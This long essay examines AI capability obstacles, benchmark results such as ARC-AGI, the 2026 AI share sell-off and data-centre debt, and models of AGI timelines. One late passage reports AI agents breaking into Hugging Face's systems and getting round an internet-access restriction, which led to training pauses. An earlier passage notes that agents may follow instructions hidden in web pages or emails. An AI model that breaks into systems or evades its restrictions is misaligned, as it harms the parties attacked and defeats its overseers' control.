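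The replacement already existed when these reports appeared. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, two months earlier, in September 2024, and had published research on rewarding the individual steps of a mathematical argument in May 2023. So the news of the plateau cannot have prompted the work. OpenAI might have noticed diminishing returns before outsiders did, but Altman was optimistic in May 2024, which suggests that the company was funding reasoning research before it knew Orion would disappoint. The disappointment probably moved more money and computing power towards a method that was already promising.

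The industry seems to have succeeded here by trying several approaches at once. This is weaker evidence that people can find a new approach within months of getting stuck. Scott Alexander's phrase "few months of confusion" describes the episode quite well, but only because researchers had already done the most difficult work.

Some people doubted that reasoning models could advance the field far because they needed so much computation. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed scores rising by equal amounts each time computing power was multiplied by the same factor. If each tenfold increase in computation adds ten percentage points, raising a score from 50 to 90 percent takes 10,000 times as much. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, gave a more hopeful example from poker, where letting a program compute for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger.

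GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many users, but AI capabilities had not stalled, even though one method had plateaued. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, a 2025 reply to an article by Marcus, argues that GPT-5 was only a small step beyond OpenAI's latest reasoning models but a very large improvement on the original GPT-4, in line with the earlier trend.

### The ARC-AGI tests

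The ARC-AGI tests should be good evidence on Marcus's central complaint, because their designers try to use problems unlike anything in the training data. In ARC-AGI-2, a system gets a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

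| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI o3, medium setting | 3.0% |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Google Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

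People average 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, published the scores for ARC-AGI-3. The earlier ones are in its paper on the benchmark and its July report on Claude Opus 5.

The two scores for Astra date from the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also carries over the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent under the Standard harness and at least 96.7 percent on every setting under the Provider Adapter harness, even with reasoning effort set to none. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from memory rather than reasoning effort.

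The harness affects other models too. A forum commenter, intenex, quotes an estimate from the official scorecard that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, would have scored about 30 percent instead of 7.8 with a similar harness. Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent should therefore be compared with Astra's 62.7. That is still a very fast rise for a test on which the best model had scored half a percent six months before.

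Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might need far more exploration than people even when they could win, but says this was wrong.

ARC Prize nevertheless doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which ordinary work often lacks. Companies also know what kind of test is coming, so they can train on similar puzzles even if they never see the actual ones. A high score shows that a system can learn new games of this type, but it is weaker evidence that the system could cope with a new kind of problem.

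A program with hardly any general ability can also do fairly well on such a test. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program they built without a neural network. It can't hold a conversation or write a letter, but it scored 13.3 percent on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, about four times o3's score on a different set of the same kind of puzzle.

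Astra did less well on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6 percent in the same month as the near-perfect score. Earlier, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) had cautioned that nobody yet knew how well Astra would do its most advanced tasks in the real world. Success at office work is closer to what most definitions of AGI require than high scores on unfamiliar games are.

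### What is still unsolved

Four weaknesses have persisted through the boom so far. The table's dates for commercial pressure are estimates of when a solution became very valuable to AI companies, usually long after researchers had described the problem.

| Weakness | Known since | Strong commercial pressure since about | Main workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 1989 | 2024 | Written notes, very long inputs, retraining |
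| Learning from few examples | 1999 or earlier | 2023 | Examples in the prompt, synthetic data |
| Reliability | 2014 or earlier | 2022, earlier for driverless cars | Checks by other software and by people |
| Adversarial inputs | 2013 | 2023 | Filters, and limits on what a system may do |

**Continual learning** is difficult partly because a network stores everything in the same weights. If developers train a model on French and then only on Finnish, each adjustment that improves its Finnish can damage its French, and nothing in the training corrects the damage. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this "catastrophic interference" in 1989. Mixing old material into the new training helps but makes each update slow and expensive. Astra's gain from a better harness shows how much memory outside the weights can help a model within a single game, but it doesn't address Byrnes's argument,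 which is about years of learning.

For most of those decades, a solution would have earned little because few products could have used one. Demand became strong only when companies began selling AI agents for long projects. Two years of strong demand is too little time to tell whether money will solve the problem.

**Learning from few examples** is possible for models within a conversation, but training them still takes far more data than a child needs. A model can pick up the meaning of "schmister" from one sentence. But Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, roughly 120,000 times the perhaps 100 million words a child hears before the age of 13. Marcus showed in 1999 that seven-month-old babies can learn a simple abstract rule from two minutes of speech. Forethought, which is optimistic about the long run, concedes that today's systems are weak at learning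 from few examples and says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training has improved.

**Reliability** matters more as tasks grow longer. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete ten steps without an error about 35 percent of the time. If a checking program catches nine in ten mistakes and the model then corrects them, the figure rises to about 90 percent. The Infobae article, whose writer builds such systems for businesses, says that until 2025 a model left to work alone for ten steps would make errors such as reporting a job finished without checking it or forgetting the middle of a long one. Rules outside the model now deal with some of these failures.

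Customers have wanted dependable answers since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Models have gradually become a good deal more reliable since then, as driverless cars did, but nobody has found a way to make them fully reliable. Marcus is right that many companies still report little financial return, and unreliable output is probably one reason.

**Adversarial inputs** are the hardest case for optimists. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to a picture too small for people to see could make a network misclassify it. A picture might consist of 150,000 numbers, and a unit in the network multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights average 0.01 in size and an attacker shifts every number by 0.004 in the direction that helps most, the total changes by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004, or 6, which may be enough to change the answer. Random shifts of the same size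 mostly cancel out and would typically change the total by only about 0.015.

Researchers have published thousands of papers on the problem. On a standard set of small photographs, the best defence in 2017 classified about 45 percent correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 3 percent. By 2024 the best result was about 74 percent, still well below the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Highly skilled systems are vulnerable too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs, using a strategy that another program had found by searching for weaknesses.

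Language models have a similar weakness, because an AI agent may follow instructions hidden in a web page or an email. For about ten years the vulnerability probably did companies little harm, since criminals had easier ways to attack them. It does more harm now that agents can read private messages and spend money. No one has found a dependable defence, despite ten years of academic work and about three years of strong commercial interest. Over the same period AI systems improved faster than almost anyone had predicted in 2013, so an obstacle can last for more than a decade without stalling progress.

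## Whether the money for AI could run out

AI developers got past so many obstacles partly because they could pay for several approaches at once. The argument that strong incentives make another AI winter unlikely depends on developers being able to keep paying until one approach works. That became less certain in the autumn of 2026, when investors sold AI shares heavily and lenders began to demand very high interest from some of the companies that build data centres.

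A company loses no cash when its share price falls, so the fall threatens research mainly when the company needs to sell new shares or borrow. AI companies now do both on an enormous scale, so they depend on investors much more than they did when they bought computers out of their profits.

### The fall since 6 October

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). On 5 November it closed 11.9 percent below the record, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), which implies a record of about 27,600. The table gives closing figures because some press accounts of the worst days were published before the markets closed.

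| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq Composite | Individual shares |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record, about 27,600 | |
| 5 November | Down 5.5%, to 24,315 | Nvidia down 9.3%, AMD 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% |
| 20 November | Down 5.3% | Nvidia down 23% over the week |
| 1 December | Up 1.3%, to 24,800 | Nvidia up 2.8% |
| 4 December | Down 2.4%, to 24,187 | Nvidia down 7.8%, CoreWeave 12.2% |

Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the fall on 20 November ended the index's worst week since 2020, in which it lost 10 percent. He adds that companies on the Nasdaq lost over $4 trillion in market value that week. The Standard (2026) also gives a loss of more than $4 trillion, but for seven large technology companies over six weeks, so the two figures don't conflict.

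By 4 December the index was about 12 percent below its record, close to where it had stood a month earlier. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, had lost roughly 40 percent since October. These are large falls, but smaller than the Nasdaq's at the end of the dot-com boom, when it lost 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002.

Anthropic raised $91 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the day before one of the worst days of the fall. After adjusting for inflation, that is about thirty times what companies and private investors put into AI in 1985. The shares soon dropped below their initial price of $83, but by 1 December they had recovered to $110.76 (The Business Times, *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies*, 2026). Two days later they reached a record. Investors were evidently still willing to fund a leading AI developer during the sell-off.

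They were much less generous to the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out the computers. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18 percent on 25 November. The price of insurance against default also hit record highs for CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and even Alphabet, Google's parent company.

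Professional investors had also become uneasy. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites Bank of America's November survey of fund managers. The share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points, and 52 percent of the managers expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months.

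### What investors were afraid of

One fear was debt. For years the "hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, had plenty of free cash flow, which is the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. But in its November review of financial stability, the European Central Bank (ECB) found that free cash flow had turned negative this year for most of them, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*.

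CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026) gives an estimate from Binance Research, part of a cryptocurrency exchange. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital projects, more than twice as much as a year earlier, while their operations brought in $199 billion. That left a shortfall of just over $30 billion, compared with a surplus of $61 billion a year before. Only Microsoft still covered its spending from cash flow. Binance is not the best authority on cloud computing, but its estimate agrees with the ECB's finding.

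Much of the borrowing doesn't appear on the companies' balance sheets. A hyperscaler signs a contract to use a data centre that another firm will own, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. Meta financed its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl held 80 percent. Under American accounting rules, a company doesn't have to record a lease as a liability until it can use the building.

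The European Central Bank (ECB) counted more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The US Federal Reserve used a different method and counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. The ECB's total had nearly quadrupled in a year, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*.

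Many of these debts will last longer than the chips they paid for, so a company could still owe money on computers that nobody wants to rent. Chip makers also lend to their customers or buy stakes in them, which makes it hard to tell how much demand would exist without that help. In its foreword, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes demand as "hard to gauge" for this reason.

Interest rates made all of this worse. The American government was paying about 5 percent on ten-year loans in early December, and traders thought the Fed was almost certain to raise its rate that month. Higher rates also reduce the value of distant profits. An investor who wants a return of 4 percent a year will pay about $68 today for $100 in ten years, but only about $61 if safe bonds pay 5 percent.

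The midterm elections of 3 November gave investors another reason to sell, because voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict data centres, which many people blame for higher electricity prices and pressure on water supplies. In *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, Oreskovic (2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who expected companies to abandon at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 percent of the capacity due to open there in 2028.

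Part of Nvidia's fall had causes specific to the company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive over a personal scandal and returned within the month, and members of Congress questioned him about chips that had reached China. These events don't explain the record cost of insuring Alphabet's debt.

### Did a capability stall cause it?

Hardly anyone in these accounts blamed a stall in AI capabilities. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) comes closest, citing a "muted response" to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20 percent below the company's target. The exact level is uncertain because Axios had reported about $70 billion in late September.

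If customers were losing interest in AI as a whole, Anthropic should have struggled too. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who thought demand had probably shifted between companies, because Anthropic's revenue was still growing healthily. A disappointing model from one developer is also weak evidence about the field.

Some investors were reacting to AI systems becoming more capable. On 3 December warnings about AI's threat to computer security unsettled the market, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), while Anthropic's shares rose 8 percent. The ECB also warned that cheaper AI models could undermine the valuations of today's leading companies, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Cheaper models would be a technical advance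 even though they would hurt companies with expensive data centres.

Technical obstacles may still have contributed indirectly, because investors doubted that AI would earn enough to repay its cost, and its unreliability probably limits what it earns. Stringham mentions a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls. A more reliable agent would be cheaper to supervise and easier to justify. AI can therefore keep improving and still disappoint investors who expected it to improve faster when they put in their money.

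Companies would need to earn a great deal to recover their spending on AI. Grace Peters's column *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر* puts capital spending by the five biggest hyperscalers at about $800 billion this year. To recover that over five years with a 7 percent return, they would need about $195 billion a year after running costs, and next year's spending would add a similar amount. AI itself would need to earn somewhat less, because buildings last longer than five years and some of the computers do other work. Still, OpenAI's entire revenue, before costs, would cover only about a quarter of the $195 billion.

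### Whether companies have cut spending

As of early December 2026, none of the largest companies has announced a cut in its total capital spending. Amazon still plans to spend about $220 billion this year. Alphabet still plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion, with another large increase in 2027. According to dpa-AFX, Alphabet's shares fell on 2 December because it intended to spend $17 billion on a new data-centre campus in Georgia. Georgia is one of the states where investors had worried about opposition to data centres. Nvidia's customers were still buying, and its latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

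Some companies appear to be growing more cautious. Peters notes that three of the largest cloud companies spent less in the third quarter than analysts had forecast. Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects that neoclouds were building for it, and Nvidia said it would be more selective about helping customers with financing. Ives expected growth in spending to peak in 2027, a year or two sooner than he had thought, but still expected that year's total to exceed $1 trillion.

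Forecasters disagree about how long the companies will need outside money. *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reported in August that analysts expected the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to fall from $180 billion in 2025 to minus $64 billion in 2026 and minus $186 billion in 2028. Peters reports a more hopeful forecast from JPMorgan Private Bank, in which the hyperscalers' free cash flow reaches its low in 2027 and turns positive again in 2028. The difference matters because on the first forecast the companies have to persuade lenders for at least two more years.

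So far, share prices have fallen and borrowing costs have risen, which is well short of an AI winter. Funding for the biggest companies has not fallen, and a winter would have to last for years. The economist Joseph Brusuelas says in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data* that the AI bubble is deflating and has not burst.

### How a financial fall could become a winter

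A funding shortage would start with a rise in the cost of capital. Investors bought the bonds for Meta's Hyperion project at a yield of 6.58 percent. A company that borrowed $10 billion for chips at that rate and repaid it in equal instalments over five years would pay about $2.4 billion a year. At the 18 percent rate on CoreWeave's bonds, it would pay about $3.2 billion a year, a third more. Some data centres that would make money at the lower rate would lose money at the higher one, so companies would delay or cancel them.

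Developers would then have less new computing power to divide between customers and research. They would be tempted to serve customers first, as in Amodei's example of a company whose sales leave less capacity for experiments. Fewer experiments would slow progress, giving customers less reason to pay more. Weaker revenue would make lenders even more cautious, further reducing the new computing power available to developers.

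The total fall in spending depends on how much further cutting each cut causes. Suppose companies cut $100 billion from their plans, and each dollar cut leads to another 30 cents of cuts. The later rounds are $30 billion, $9 billion and so on, for a total of 100 / (1 − 0.3), or about $143 billion. If each dollar leads to another 80 cents, the total is $500 billion, well over half of what the five biggest spenders will invest this year. If it leads to another dollar or more, the cuts don't die out on their own. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for AI, but a winter requires it to be large.

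Financial links between the companies probably raise the risk that the money runs out. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and count gains in their value as income, so a fall in Anthropic's shares would hurt their profits. Oracle has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI, and its shares fell more than 9 percent on the day of the news about OpenAI's revenue.

A cut in spending takes time to reduce the computing power available for research. Suppose a company has doubled its spending every year, buying 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 units of computing power, and each unit works for five years. It owns 31 units. If it then halves its spending and buys 8, the oldest unit wears out and the company owns 38. If it keeps halving its spending each year, it owns 40 after the second cut, and the total starts to fall only in the third year. But growth slows immediately, from about 100 percent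 a year to 23 percent in the first year of cuts, which could still delay progress that depends on ever larger training runs.

### What could break the chain

Existing revenue is the most obvious protection, and makers of expert systems had far less of it. Croucher notes that even the ECB accepts hyperscalers' earnings have so far roughly kept up with expectations. The four big cloud companies also had about $2.3 trillion of orders by August, but these are less certain than they look because some come from AI developers that must raise money before they can pay.

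The largest companies also have profitable businesses that don't depend on AI developers, such as Google's search advertising. They can keep funding research through a few bad years if they choose to, and they might buy data centres cheaply from neoclouds that fail. Their long-term contracts also make it hard to cut spending suddenly. Those contracts would keep new computers arriving for a while, but they could leave the companies with heavier losses if demand never caught up.

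Governments might step in, since many now regard AI as essential to national security. They could certainly keep research going, but replacing private investment would be much harder. After adjusting for inflation, the five biggest companies now spend as much in little more than a day as DARPA spent on Strategic Computing in ten years. Many governments also have heavy debts. Realtid's *ECB varnar* reports the ECB vice-president's warning that AI companies' borrowing could compete with government borrowing and raise the cost of funding.

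Better algorithms would let researchers make progress with fewer computers. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving about every eight months, a developer could do nearly three times as much with the same chips after a year. This would protect progress more than investors' returns, because a rival could use the same methods to offer a similar service at a lower price.

The internet after 2000 is the most encouraging comparison. Telecommunications companies had borrowed heavily to lay cables, and many went bankrupt when demand fell short. Buyers could then get the bankrupt companies' cables for a fraction of their original cost and offer cheap connections. The number of people online grew from roughly 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005, and Croucher points out that demand eventually caught up with the networks.

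Data centres could stay useful after a crash, as the fibre-optic cables laid during the dot-com boom did, but AI chips lose their value much faster. A cable laid in 1999 was still useful ten years later, whereas a ten-year-old AI chip is nearly worthless. The internet could also spread for years on technology that already existed. AI could spread the same way as companies find more uses for existing models, but that wouldn't solve the remaining obstacles to AGI. The comparison therefore gives good reason to expect that people will keep using AI after a crash, but weaker reason to expect that the best systems will keep improving as quickly.

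### Limits that money removes slowly

Progress could also slow while investors are still eager to pay. AI chips need very fast memory, which comes almost entirely from three manufacturers. By autumn 2025, one of them, SK Hynix, had already sold everything it could make in 2026. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but a new one takes years. Power stations and transmission lines are also slow to build. Some companies generate their own electricity instead of relying on the grid, as SpaceX reportedly plans to do with fuel cells at a data centre in Texas, but this usually costs more.

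Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said after the midterms that building in the United States would become harder and that every hyperscaler was considering other countries. Moving abroad would take time and might require the US government's permission to export chips. However, Peters argues that restrictions make companies' existing data centres more valuable. Slower construction could also leave fewer data centres empty if demand is lower than expected. The votes might therefore make a financial crash less severe, even as they reduce the computing power available for research.

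Companies may also stop their own work because it has become dangerous. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got round a restriction on internet access, and the Wall Street Journal reported it had shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

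A larger reward doesn't clearly shorten pauses like these. It gives a company a reason to invest in safeguards, but also a reason to resume before they are good enough. Another accident could then bring a longer halt or a government order. The pauses of 2026 were too short to amount to a capability stall, and by the end of November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2.

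## What bottlenecks and incentives imply for AI timelines

An unsolved technical problem, a shortage of chips or a loss of investors' patience could each delay AGI, but identifying these obstacles isn't enough to predict when it will arrive. Many forecasters start from history, arguing that because researchers once predicted human-level AI far too early, today's predictions are probably too early as well.

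### Lessons from earlier forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) examined that argument for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, by checking many published predictions in their original sources. He concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate even that period's optimism. The usual example is Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or face-to-face contact.

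Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made at least one factual error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent expected human-level AI within twenty years, while 42 percent thought it would take more than fifty.

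The 1980s boom is even weaker evidence that AGI forecasts are always too early, because it was mostly about expert systems. Muehlhauser knew of only three published predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all of them extrapolations of computing power. The second winter followed disappointment with a commercial product, so we can learn little from it about how well people forecast AGI. The wider record isn't a much better sample, because 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

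Muehlhauser was more impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 criticism of the AI methods of the day he found largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. But even if people know that one family of methods will fail, they can't infer from that how long researchers will take to find another. In 1961 Claude Shannon suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component has a job that anyone can easily describe. That is a fair description of a neural network, and he warned that such a computer might be very hard to invent. Although he recognised this obstacle, the date he predicted that same year for a science-fiction robot was badly wrong.

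In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978. By 1970, he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his estimate moved sixteen years later, which is reasonable for someone discovering that a problem is harder than he thought.

In March 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5 percent. He defined a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. The definition sets no minimum duration, and he acknowledged that it could include episodes that hardly look like a winter. By his figures, corporate investment in AI fell 49 percent from 2014 to 2015, in the middle of the deep learning boom, and hardly anyone calls that a winter.

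Grunewald thought investors would stay as long as AI kept becoming more useful, although he also listed regulation, accidents, war and a severe recession as possible causes of a winter. So far he has been right. Yearly investment has grown enormously, and none of the largest companies has announced a cut. But the 5 percent chance of a winter over nearly seven years works out to about 0.8 percent a year, or roughly 2 percent for the three years to 2030. That seems too low now that AI companies depend so heavily on lenders and AI shares have fallen so far since October.

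He also put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, at 50 percent by 2040 and 80 percent by 2045. Several prominent forecasters now expect it much sooner.

### A simple model of delay

A simple model can illustrate how obstacles and incentives affect a timeline, though nobody knows the true numbers. Suppose researchers get past an obstacle at a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance per year that they succeed if they haven't already. The chance that the obstacle lasts more than *T* years is then e^(−hT), and the average wait is 1/*h* years.

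| Hazard rate *h* | Average wait | Chance it outlasts 5 years | Chance it outlasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 61% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 22% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 years | 5% | 0.2% |

Researchers get past a problem at a higher rate if they can also bypass it. For example, if the rate is 0.1 for solving the problem and 0.2 for finding a way around it, the combined rate is 0.3.

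Larger rewards raise the rate too, but they don't remove the delay. A reward that triples *h* from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the average wait from ten years to a little over three, but the obstacle still has a 22 percent chance of lasting more than five years. The effect could be much smaller. In Popp's data on energy, a 10 percent rise in prices led to only 3.5 percent more patents in the long run. If *h* responded that weakly, a reward ten times as large would raise it from 0.1 to about 0.22, and the chance of a delay of over five years would fall from 61 to 33 percent.

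AGI probably requires researchers to overcome more than one obstacle. Suppose there are five independent obstacles, each with a rate of 0.3 per year. Each has a 78 percent chance of being overcome within five years, but the chance that all five will be is only 0.78⁵, or about 28 percent. That leaves about a 72 percent chance that at least one will remain after five years.

The total delay depends on whether researchers can see all five obstacles at the start and work on them at the same time. If they can, they overcome the first after 1/(5 × 0.3) years on average, the next after another 1/(4 × 0.3), and so on, which adds up to 7.6 years. If each obstacle appears only after researchers have overcome the one before, the average total is 5/0.3, or 16.7 years.

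In the second case, doubling every rate would cut the average from 16.7 years to 8.3, while revealing all the obstacles at the start would cut it to 7.6. This supports Benson-Tilsen's emphasis on unnoticed obstacles, and it suggests that a company might gain as much from large, early trials that expose hidden problems as from doubling its effort on known ones.

Real obstacles are rarely independent. A single advance removed most of the limits on Marcus's 2018 list that deep learning overcame. If one advance removed all five obstacles in the example, the average wait would again be 3.3 years.

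Nobody knows *h* in advance, but how long an obstacle has already lasted is evidence about it. Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be easy (*h* = 0.6 per year) or hard (*h* = 0.05 per year). The chance of lasting five years is 5 percent for an easy obstacle and 78 percent for a hard one. If the obstacle lasts that long, the probability that it is hard rises from 50 percent to 0.78/(0.78 + 0.05), or about 94 percent. The average remaining wait also rises, from about 11 years to 19. The same logic applies to Good's predicted date, which moved later as time passed.

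This reasoning only works for years when people were seriously trying to solve the problem. Continual learning is an old problem, but companies have badly wanted a solution for only about two years. On the same assumptions, two years of failure raise the chance that it is a hard problem from 50 to 75 percent. For adversarial inputs, three years of failure despite strong commercial interest raise the chance to 84 percent, not counting the decade of academic work. A hard problem may still not matter much, and adversarial inputs haven't so far.

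The rate *h* could also change with the money or computing power behind the search. If *h* stays at 0.3, an obstacle has a 5 percent chance of lasting ten years. If *h* drops to 0.1 after the third year, the chance rises to 20 percent.

### Why progress might slow around 2030

Benjamin Todd expects a drop of this kind. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, he defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. He argues that researchers are most likely to discover how to build one while the computing power and number of people devoted to AI are growing fastest, as they are now.

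The total computing power for AI has been growing about threefold a year, and Todd thinks that can continue until at least 2028. After that, the main constraint may be the supply of chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, which already take up about half of its most advanced production capacity. Once AI chips use most of the rest, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. Todd thinks ASML might be able to support only 20 percent annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also improve by 30 percent a year, computing power would grow by about 56 percent a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56).

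Computing power grows ninefold in two years if it triples every year, but the same growth takes almost five years at 56 percent a year. Todd estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the supply of researchers also grew more slowly. Electricity could be another limit, since AI chips may use 4 percent of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would require 40 percent.

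The argument depends on progress getting harder. After 2030 the field would still have far more researchers and computers than it has today, so if each discovery took the same effort as the last, discoveries would arrive faster than they do now. They would slow down only if each one took more effort, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips and corn seed. That is probably true of AI too, but nobody has measured how quickly the effort rises.

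Assuming nobody imposes a major pause, Todd gives a 40 percent chance to AI with transformative effects arriving in the next few years, 30 percent to its arriving later but before 2036, and 30 percent to everything else, including a long period in which AI remains a tool. He says these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If "the next few years" means before 2030, they imply a chance of about 15 percent a year until then and about 11 percent a year from 2030 to 2035. His description of a "moment of truth" between 2028 and 2032 suggests a steeper decline, although the chance might fall much further after 2035.

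He also argues that incentives push researchers to look for a new method when the current one starts to give diminishing returns. New ways of improving models have turned up every year or two. Reasoning models, for example, arrived just as pre-training seemed to be slowing. He therefore expects at least one new method by 2030. If such methods arrive at random, once every two years on average, the chance that none arrives in the next four years is about 14 percent. For advances as large as deep learning or the transformer, which have come about once a decade, that chance is 67 percent. The odds of getting what AGI needs before 2030 are therefore good if it needs only another improvement like reasoning models, but fairly poor if it needs a larger advance.

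Todd thinks the best argument against early AGI is that AI may remain bad at long, vaguely defined work that depends on a lot of context. No program can quickly check whether such work is good, so reinforcement learning doesn't help much. Suppose coding takes half of a software engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The engineer still needs 55 percent of the original time, 50 percent for other work and 5 percent for coding, so overall productivity doesn't quite double. If most jobs are like this, AI revenue would eventually stop growing and companies could no longer justify ever larger investments. A technical obstacle would then cause a loss of funding, much as it did with expert systems.

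Todd thinks AI is improving at messy work too, and when his forecasts have been wrong, they have been too cautious. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had nearly mastered the hardest part of it. But mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check answers in, so his underestimate is weak evidence about the messy work he is worried about.

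### How much a slowdown in computing power could cost

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to put a number on the delay. They used the "time horizon", a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes with a given reliability. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon for software tasks at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months. The argument has four steps:

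1. The time horizon depends on computing power used for training, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power *E*. The rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly.
3. If *E* grows steadily, *A* settles into growing λ/β times as fast.
4. Computing power therefore helps twice, through bigger training runs and through better algorithms, and the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power.

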